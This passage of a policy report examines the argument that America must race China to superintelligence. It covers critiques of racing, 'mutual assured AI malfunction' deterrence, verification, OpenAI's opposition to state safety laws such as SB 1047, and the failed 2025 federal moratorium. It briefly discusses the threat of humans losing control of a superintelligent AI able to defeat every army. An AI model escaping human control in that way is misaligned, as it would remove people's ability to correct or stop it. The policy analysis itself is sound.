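- America might hide the project, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely because of the construction, electricity and staff it would need.
- China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the research, America won't stay ahead, but if it can't, an attack becomes China's main way of keeping up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* builds on this argument and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

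Even if the race didn't lead to war, America would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could only give a decisive advantage if AI improved extremely fast, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress. But fast progress also makes AI harder to control, because methods that work on one system may fail on a much more capable one a few months later. Losing control would be especially dangerous if the AI were powerful enough to defeat every army on earth.

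The last danger would remain even if the AI obeyed perfectly. Whoever gave it orders, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same advantage over other Americans as America had over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier. A coup would end the democracy that people who want America to win usually say they are defending.

The argument about speed is less conclusive than the rest. AI might improve quickly enough to leave China behind but slowly enough for safety researchers to keep up. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead depends on something like this. Katzke and Futerman reply that, with slower progress, rivals would foresee the result and have time to steal the technology or attack. They are probably right about the theft, but it isn't obvious that China would start a war over a lead that was growing by a few months a year.

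Their argument also applies only to a race to superintelligence, as they acknowledge. America can try to keep a general advantage in technology without joining such a race, and they thought this was the dominant approach in Washington at the time. So their argument applies to Aschenbrenner, but not to a lobbyist who says that state AI laws will make American companies lose customers.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

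*Superintelligence Strategy*, published three months later by a more surprising group (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), also argued against a crash programme. They agreed with Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack such a programme, but hoped that the threat of attack would keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Eric Schmidt had chaired the national commission that declared in 2021 that America "must win". According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, was one of the Silicon Valley leaders who had argued for years that America must beat China at all costs.

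They call their theory "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build superintelligence alone, its rivals are in danger whether or not that country can control it, so the rivals will try to disable the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the project's data or software so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself. Because each government knows this, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

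Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could protect such a project. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They also advise against trying to make American labs secure against China, which Aschenbrenner had made his first condition. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that driving them out would hurt America more than it helped. Secrecy would also frighten rivals.

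They cite the commission's recommendation of a Manhattan Project as an example of what not to do. The desert compound they describe, easily visible to satellites, is closer to Aschenbrenner's idea than to the commission's, but their objection to an open attempt at dominance applies to both.

Hendrycks and colleagues have much the same worry about haste as Armstrong and colleagues. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be defeat.

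They oppose competing for sole possession of superintelligence, but they still want America to compete in other ways. They recommend making advanced chips at home in case of trouble over Taiwan, securing supplies of drones, using AI in the armed forces and making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. They also favour stronger export controls, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states.

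They also reject what they call a "hands-off" strategy. Its supporters oppose any requirements on AI companies, even tests for whether a model can help make weapons, for fear that such rules could let China win. They write that, from a national security perspective, this is "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy".

Deterrence also has problems. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the reward for getting AGI first is so great that each side will rush to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first still expects to be destroyed, but a country that finishes superintelligence first might expect to be safe, so the threat has to work before it finishes.

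Rivals must therefore recognise a dangerous project in time, which seems harder than Hendrycks and colleagues allow. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company might move from ordinary products to superintelligence without outsiders being sure when. Rivals that act too early may start a war over an ordinary product, while those that wait too long will not have deterred the project. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of retaliation means, and to build large data centres far from cities. Both measures would make a mistake less deadly, but neither would help a government decide when to act.

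### Restraint without proof

Supporters of racing often ask why America should hold back when it can't check whether China is doing the same. Critics give three different answers.

Tegmark thinks the US and China can start without an agreement. Neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the US government wants to be overthrown by a machine, so each should, out of self-interest, stop its own companies from building AGI. They could cooperate later to make other countries do the same. This works if leaders are nearly certain that AGI is uncontrollable, but if they think it is merely risky, each has to worry that the other will build it. One of his readers also pointed out that a government could enforce strict standards on consumer products while its army built AGI in secret.

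Katzke and Futerman accept that each side's choice depends on the other's, but they deny that this makes a race inevitable. They think superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, the countries each score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

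Suppose America thinks there is a probability *q* that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* to America, and racing is worth 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so America could be far from certain that China will hold back and still do better by holding back itself.

This result depends on giving racing alone a value of 2, however. If it were worth 9, America would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, America would race even if it trusted China completely, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they expect a lone racer to suffer a war, lose control or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would choose a much higher one, since they think democracies could win and use the victory well. The disagreement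 over verification is therefore largely the earlier disagreement about whether winning is worth anything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, America is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. To change its mind, inspectors would only have to convince it that the chance of China doing so is below 10%, not prove that China has no project.

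The 2013 model suggests that restraint can be worthwhile even if the other side carries on. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the trailing side can expect 0.3 from the race, because the leader's AI has an even chance of working and would be worth 0.6 to it. If the trailing side dropped out, the leader could afford to be completely safe, and the expected value would double to 0.6. But the leader has to believe that its rival has really gone. A country that has stopped would then want inspectors as much as its rival does. (This assumes that an unhurried developer can make AI safe, which Tegmark would dispute.)

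However, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Katzke and Futerman cite, found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that this problem would ruin any treaty covering AI in general, because armies and hospitals use much the same systems. They think a treaty on superintelligence alone is more promising, because building superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nothing in the economy would depend on it until it was built. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further checks.

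That distinction has become harder to draw because the companies most likely to build superintelligence already sell earlier versions of the same general-purpose models and use them for AI research. An inspector at one of their data centres would have to decide whether a training run was for next year's product or something much more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman warned in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would also make a project easier to hide. One of Tegmark's readers expected that governments would have to police home computers within ten years. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concluded that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and proposed alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

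Hendrycks and colleagues are the least trusting. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without inspection, each side would assume that the other was cheating. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives a government something to bargain with, because a country that doesn't want its data centres attacked has a reason to let inspectors confirm that the centres are harmless.

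They suggest that AI could do some of the inspecting, though they call the idea speculative. It would examine a facility's code and commands and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules. The host country would keep its secrets, and its rival wouldn't learn how close the race was. In the 2013 model, that kind of knowledge makes developers reckless.

None of this is a reason to delay ordinary safety rules at home. Hendrycks and colleagues want the American government to test whether a company's safeguards stop its models from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Those tests would protect Americans from terrorists who use American models, even if China didn't run the same tests.

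## OpenAI's case against state safety laws, 2024 to 2025

California nearly required tests of that kind in 2024. In February, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down if they posed a serious threat. They would also have had to write safety protocols for dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons, and the state attorney general could have enforced those protocols. Developers would not have needed government approval to release a model.

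Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

Andreessen Horowitz, which funded the website against the bill, was a predictable opponent. OpenAI's opposition was more surprising because the company's stated purpose was to build AGI safely. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged the Senate to create a federal agency that would license and audit powerful models, as Goldman recalls in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). SB 1047 would have required much less than a licence, though under state rather than federal law.

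At that 2023 hearing, Altman had also warned that regulation might slow American industry enough for "China or somebody else" to progress faster, according to *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). Over the next two years, OpenAI made this argument more often and the one about licences less often.

### Altman's two futures

On July 25, 2024, Altman published an article in The Washington Post about who would control AI. He argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology's benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. America was ahead, but he thought it could easily lose its lead.

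He wanted a US-led coalition to do four things. American companies would protect their models and training data from theft. Government and industry would build many more data centres and power plants. Washington would clarify its rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and use its lead to draw more countries into the coalition. The world would also need new institutions to set norms for AI, "with a particular focus on safety". He suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a network of national AI safety institutes, and thought this would require ongoing dialogue with China.

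Much of this resembles the entente strategy in Dario Amodei's essay, but Altman published his article about eleven weeks before that essay, so he can't have taken the ideas from it. He could have read Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which came out seven weeks before his article. Both Altman and Aschenbrenner worried about stolen models and a shortage of electricity. But Altman's article contains none of Aschenbrenner's more distinctive ideas, such as an intelligence explosion or a decisive military advantage, and doesn't mention AGI.

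Altman was not arguing against regulation either. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), an interview about the article, he wanted both Washington and the state governments to act more urgently. "I don't think we're seeing the level of seriousness that this warrants", he said.

### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

Less than four weeks later, on August 21, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed a letter telling Wiener that the company opposed his bill (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them because they affected national security. He wrote that the federal government already had experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing to hire them would make the shortage of such experts worse.

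Kwon mentioned China only once, writing that a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China" and promote democratic values. He didn't claim that SB 1047 would put China ahead. He then cited Altman's article, which had suggested sharing AI with allies and poorer countries, and argued that such decisions involved export controls and investment rules that only the federal government could manage. OpenAI was using Altman's article to help explain why a state should stay out, although Altman had told Axios that states should hurry up.

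Kwon's other main worry was that SB 1047 would drive engineers and companies out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Californians could reasonably worry about that, but it has little to do with China, because a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American.

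Wiener answered the same day, pointing out that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He argued that the bill would only require the labs to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised in public. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) names as supporters Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Two former OpenAI researchers also wrote to criticise the company's position, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

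Kwon was right that the federal government is better placed to do some of this testing. Testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon depends partly on classified information, which California doesn't have. But there was no federal law for California to defer to. Kwon pointed to voluntary commitments, an executive order by President Biden and several bills that Congress hadn't passed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

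### The filing of March 2025

The Trump administration then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include, and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, filed the company's fifteen-page submission on March 13 (Lehane, 2025). The first of its five groups of proposals was about overriding state law.

Lehane opens by describing an American industry that is approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 target comes from China's 2017 plan, which was about AI in general. Lehane's wording could easily lead a reader to think that Beijing had set a date for beating America to AGI, which it had not.

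Lehane says China has four advantages: it can marshal money, energy and talent by decree, it can press its AI on countries that want its infrastructure loans, it can train on copyrighted work without worrying about lawsuits, and it can benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws. He writes that these laws are "easier to enforce" against American companies than Chinese ones, and that they could impose burdens that "may hinder" American competitiveness.

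The point about enforcement is fair. DeepSeek lets anyone download models such as R1 for free. California could fine an American company that offered R1 as a service, but it would have trouble making DeepSeek itself do any testing.

Lehane makes much weaker claims about state laws than about copyright. He writes that if Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones can't, "the race for AI is effectively over", but he makes no such prediction about safety laws. OpenAI was then defending itself against copyright suits by The New York Times and others, so it had an obvious reason to describe the copyright threat in the strongest terms. Still, if Lehane's emphasis reflects what OpenAI believed, the company considered state safety laws far from the biggest threat to America's lead.

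He wanted a bargain in which AI companies would work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would share what they knew about their models' risks and abilities, and could test the models at secure government sites. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on "frontier model security", and his example was SB 1047. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can preempt state law.

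SB 1047 had been vetoed more than five months earlier, and no state had a comparable law in force. As evidence of the problem, Lehane cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Most bills never become law, and these covered many different uses of AI. Fortune (2025) reported a count of 741 from the R Street Institute, a think tank, and noted that many overlapped. Texas and California, for instance, were both considering bills on discrimination by AI. Lehane offered companies "relief" from all 781 bills, but the preemption he described covered only frontier security and would leave a law on biased hiring software in place, so it isn't clear how much he was asking for.

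### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

Lehane agrees with Aschenbrenner and Amodei that AGI is near and that China is close behind. Like them, he wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft. He also wants the government to have manufacturers fill orders for data centre turbines and transformers first, much as the congressional commission proposed four months earlier.

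Lehane doesn't adopt their reasons for caution. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that developers could afford to stop and do safety work. Lehane wants to extend the lead and never suggests using any of it for that purpose. He mentions hacking and weapons among the risks of frontier models, but not the possibility of people losing control of AGI. His democratic principles include developers following "common-sense technical standards" and "being held accountable" when they don't. But nothing in the bargain would hold them accountable, because any company could decline to take part.

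This looks like what one would expect if OpenAI had borrowed the argument, but there is little other evidence that it did. Lehane cites Altman's writing and OpenAI's policy papers, but not Aschenbrenner or Amodei. OpenAI could also have developed the argument on its own, because it had been talking about AGI since its founding, and Altman had reportedly warned intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017.

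Altman's own safety condition is the one that OpenAI demonstrably dropped. In July 2024 he wanted international institutions focused on safety, and talks with China about them. Eight months later OpenAI proposed global bans on Chinese AI equipment and a compact among allies, but left out the talks with China.

### Google and Anthropic

Other companies answered the same White House request, and Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that they didn't all want the same things. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for preemption of state laws on frontier AI, but it argued that conflicting rules would slow development and didn't mention China at that point. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and ignored the harm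 done by misguided rules.

Anthropic (2025) had filed a week before OpenAI. It expected Amodei's "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, so it saw at least as much at stake in the contest with China as OpenAI did. But it did not ask for relief from state laws. It wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and build up the ability to test powerful models, American or foreign. It also wanted developers "like Anthropic" to be required to test for critical national security risks if the government's testing found evidence of them.

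The companies also disagreed about a Biden administration rule, issued that January, that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips.

| | State laws on frontier AI | Safety testing | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Preempt them for companies that join a federal scheme | Voluntary | Keep the three tiers, but put more countries in the top one |
| Google | Preempt them | Develop standards with industry | Reduce the burden on American cloud companies |
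| Anthropic | No request | Required if the government finds critical risks | Tighten the controls and close loopholes |

Each company's requests on chips suited its business. Google sells cloud computing around the world, OpenAI wanted to build data centres abroad, and chip controls hold back the Chinese laboratories that undercut Anthropic on price. OpenAI and Anthropic also used the same Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, to support opposite positions on oversight. Lehane took R1 as evidence that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and wanted fewer obligations for American developers. Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. It wanted the government to be able to examine such models quickly.

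All three did want some rules removed. They asked for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, and Google called energy the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The chairman, Ted Cruz, said in his opening remarks that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that the way to do it was to regulate AI as lightly as the internet had been regulated in the 1990s (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official record, 2025).

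Altman (2025) told senators in his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, that American-led AI had to prevail over authoritarian AI. He was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, but he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. This is a much lower bar than being able to do virtually any mental task, and a country that reached it first would not obviously dominate the world. The statement has one short paragraph on safety and no request about state laws.

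The senators raised those themselves. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Cruz described SB 1047 as a kind of motor vehicle department for registering AI models and claimed that it was "overwhelmingly defeated", although California's legislators had passed it. He then asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed European system in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman replied that it "would be disastrous".

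European-style approval was also fairly close to what Altman had proposed in 2023, since an agency that licenses models decides which ones may go ahead. SB 1047, however, wouldn't have required approval from anyone. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anybody on the committee was proposing European-style approval either, and asked Altman whether it was enough for the industry to regulate itself.

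Altman said no. He thought "some policy is good", but as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that it could go too far. He may have been sincere. By 2025 OpenAI had dealt with many more regulators than in 2023, and it also had a lot more to lose from them.

He gave one concrete example of the harm regulation had done. When OpenAI launched a major feature or model, it often had to announce that Europeans couldn't have it yet, because of the long process that European rules required. The delay hurt European customers, but it didn't stop OpenAI from developing the model or selling it elsewhere. A similar law in California would be harder to work around, because few American companies could do without customers in the state.

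### Would safety rules cost America the lead?

The China argument works against a safety law only if the law takes away a meaningful part of America's lead. That depends on what kind of delay the law causes.

If a law made every developer spend two weeks testing each finished model, every release would come two weeks later. The lead over China would shrink by two weeks only once, because researchers could start on the next model during testing. A law that slowed research itself by 5% would be much worse, because it would shrink the lead by about 18 days every year. During the hearing, Senator Cynthia Lummis put America's lead at about six months. The testing law would reduce that lead slightly, but the slowdown in research could eliminate it within ten years.

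SB 1047 was mostly a law of the first kind, though its paperwork would also have taken up some researchers' time. The witnesses were more worried about other delays. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that his company could usually get state and local permits for a data centre in six to nine months, but that the biggest obstacle, a federal permit for building on wetlands, took 18 to 24 months. This is the kind of delay that adds up, because a shortage of data centres slows everything a developer does. Preempting state AI laws would not shorten it.

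Smith also thought the winner would be the country whose technology was most widely adopted abroad. If he's right, a delay of a few weeks matters less than whether foreign buyers trust American AI, and safety testing might increase that trust.

There is little direct evidence of what compliance costs. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wrote that start-ups were delaying their AI plans because regulation was uncertain, and that laws in 50 states would create "impossible compliance burdens". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) valued the AI governance industry, which helps companies manage such rules, at $227 million. That is less than 0.1% of the $350 billion or more that four American technology companies spent on capital investment in 2025. The figure excludes the cost of the companies' own staff and of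 any delay, so the true cost must be higher. Scott Alexander's estimate, which allows for both, is many times larger but still small, at 1% or 2% of the cost of a training run.

California's SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. By Sebastian Raschka's figures, China's best open models have since got closer to the American frontier. Smuggled chips and the copying of American models are likelier explanations than the law, although the industry could say that it predicted the narrowing gap. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which most developers could manage without slowing down their research.

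### China's own rules

The argument also assumes that Chinese developers are free of such burdens. In a June 2023 article, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that nearly the opposite was true. Helen Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and the article disputed what the company's chief executive had told the Senate the month before.

Toner and colleagues found China's rules unusually detailed and demanding. Since January 2023, China had required companies offering generative AI to "dispel rumors" spread by their products, which made the companies responsible if a chatbot contradicted the Communist Party. Draft rules from that April would have required developers to verify that their training data and everything their models produced were true. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's chatbots weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the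 Tiananmen Square massacre.

They also argued that America could regulate from a position of strength, because Chinese developers were at least two or three years behind and relied on American research. They found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia's chips and only three trained on Chinese ones.

That last part is out of date, because the gap is now a matter of months. Anyone who accepted regulation only because China was years behind would have to reconsider. The slipstream comparison has proved more accurate, since Chinese developers have come much closer without clearly taking the lead.

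Beijing softened the April draft rules before they took effect in August 2023, and exempted research and products not offered to the public. But a company launching a chatbot for the Chinese public still has to undergo a security assessment and register with the government. This is roughly the system of advance approval that Altman called disastrous, and Chinese companies went from years behind to months behind while subject to it.

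This doesn't prove that regulation is harmless. Chinese companies might have caught up even faster without it, and catching up is easier than leading. Most of the rules also concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, so they place few limits on a laboratory that trains a model and releases it worldwide. They do very little to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, as Anthropic's test of R1 suggests. American safety laws could well impose duties that Chinese developers don't have, but it isn't true that China wins by leaving its AI companies alone.

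### Fifty sets of rules

The industry has a better argument, which doesn't depend on China. Lummis asked Altman what would happen if each state wrote its own AI rules. He said it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets, and he wanted one light federal framework instead. None of the other witnesses disagreed when she asked. Michael Intrator, the head of CoreWeave, added that a company might invest heavily in a data centre and then find that a new state law stopped it from fully using the building.

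An AI developer can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, the way a car maker can fit different exhaust systems, so in practice it has to satisfy every state at once. If two states define "catastrophic risk" differently, its lawyers have to work through both definitions, and if one state demands a disclosure that another forbids, it can't obey both. A large company can hire people to deal with this, but a small one may give up. Even Fortune, in an article unfriendly to OpenAI, thought the industry was right to fear differing state laws.

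The burden of complying with several state laws depends on how they differ. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so it has to report faster but doesn't need a second system. Many differences between safety laws are like this, and in those cases the total burden is closer to that of the strictest law than to the sum of all of them. Laws that contradict each other are a bigger problem, but the numbers the industry likes to cite, such as 781 bills, don't show how many laws do. The frontier safety laws also don't apply to most start-ups. SB 1047, for example, covered only models that cost more than $100 million.

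A patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one national law, which could be strict, rather than no law at all. In 2024 Kwon at least claimed to want federal regulation. Lehane's March 2025 proposal would have replaced state laws with a voluntary scheme, and the moratorium that the House passed two weeks after Altman's testimony would have blocked state laws without adding any federal safety rules.

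That August, OpenAI proposed a more constructive answer. It had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) told Newsom that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. He suggested that the state treat any developer that had signed the code as complying with California's law. This would remove most of the duplication while keeping the safety requirements.

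Lehane also warned in the same letter that Chinese companies would benefit from state rules that burdened their American competitors with "inconsistent standards", and he asked Newsom to imagine California's aerospace industry fighting the Space Race under rules that impeded innovation. His warning is harder to accept because OpenAI had volunteered for similar rules in Europe and evidently didn't expect them to hand China the lead. The Space Race isn't a great example either. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA delayed crewed flights for about twenty months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and America still reached the Moon first.

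Lehane's proposal also had a loophole. A developer could satisfy California either by signing the European code or by making a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, under which the government tested its models for dangers to national security. These agreements were voluntary, and the company and the agency negotiated the terms, so a developer that found the European code too demanding could have chosen an easier agreement instead. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. Altman still held a similar position in June 2026, when he asked Congress to pay for government testing of AI models but not to make approval mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

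## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state safety laws in exchange for voluntary testing. Two months later, House Republicans proposed broader protection that required nothing from the companies in return. Their clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI, including laws on catastrophic risks, chatbots and hiring software. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14, and the House passed it on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, as part of President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts.

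That vote is weak evidence of what representatives thought of the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package and later said she hadn't noticed the moratorium in it. She called the clause "a pause for 10 years in federalism", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that a coalition of Democratic state legislators had objected on the day of the committee vote, citing the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government.

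### The case for a moratorium

Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. In his opening statement at the May 8 hearing where Sam Altman testified, he had cited the early internet as his model. He said that in 1998 Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. He contrasted this with Europe, whose economy was about as large as America's in 1993 and is now much smaller.

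The precedent is weaker than Cruz suggested. The 1998 law originally lasted three years, not ten, and it covered only taxes, so a state could still punish an online company for defrauding its customers. Cruz also credited part of America's growth to shale oil and gas, which had nothing to do with internet policy.

In his statement, according to the official record published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he relied on Bill Clinton's internet policy and a European Commission report, and on nothing from AI safety. He also cited China to attack the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, which he said would have handed important markets to Chinese companies. Dario Amodei had cited the same rivalry as a reason to limit chip exports.

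Cruz's argument didn't depend on AGI either. In *We Must Do Both*, a Senate Commerce Committee release about two AI summits he attended that September, he says the winner's values "are going to be reflected in AI" and that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of surveillance. That could happen with fairly ordinary AI products if much of the world used Chinese ones.

Supporters of the moratorium repeated the China argument throughout June. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee collected their statements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which said the measure "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race". The chief executive of INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, called it essential to "winning America's AI race with China". Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas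 Tribune (2025) that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down". None of these statements included an estimate of how large the effect would be.

### Why it failed in the Senate

Senate rules forced Cruz to change the House clause. The tax package could pass with 50 votes instead of the usual 60 only if each provision directly affected the budget, and a plain ban on state laws did not. So Cruz made the ban a condition of funding, under which states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure could not regulate AI for ten years.

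This gave senators a new reason to oppose it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, including money for rural areas. The committee denied that the measure went that far, but senators from rural states now had to consider whether a vote meant to help beat China might lose their states money for internet connections.

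Republicans also had only a 53 to 47 majority in the Senate, so four Republican defections would be enough to remove the clause if every Democrat agreed. The Texas Tribune listed four Republicans among the clause's fiercest critics: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

Many Republicans objected to the moratorium mainly on federalism grounds. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with legislators from all 50 states. They were often defending their own states' laws. Republican-led Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without permission, and the Republican governor of Texas had just signed a broad AI law.

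Child safety made the moratorium even harder to defend. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The race with China is a poor answer to her objection. The moratorium was so broad that it would have blocked many laws restricting how chatbots talk to children, and such laws do little to slow the training of frontier models.

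Finally, many conservatives distrusted the companies that stood to benefit. Blackburn warned that the measure could let them "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the measure and that it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Meta's support gave senators who thought the company had already harmed children a reason to vote no.

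Cruz almost saved the moratorium over the last weekend of June, when he and Blackburn agreed to cut it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. But critics noticed that the exemptions would not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn pulled out on Monday night, citing problems with the language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, after 4 a.m. on July 1.

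The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he had lost, and that Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the entire tax package. Cruz claimed that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He may have been right, since the moratorium still seemed to have a chance of passing on Monday evening.

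Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union. He didn't mention the Republican governors who also opposed it. They thought that states' rights and children mattered too, and generally hadn't argued that China was harmless or that America should fall behind. The China argument gave them no reason to care less about states' rights or children.

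### Safety advocates use the China argument

Amodei argued against the moratorium on safety grounds in The New York Times on June 5, 2025. He said he sympathised with people who feared that a patchwork of state laws would help China, and that he supported chip controls and the use of AI in national defence. But he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in The Verge Today's *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*). He wrote that AI might fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune).

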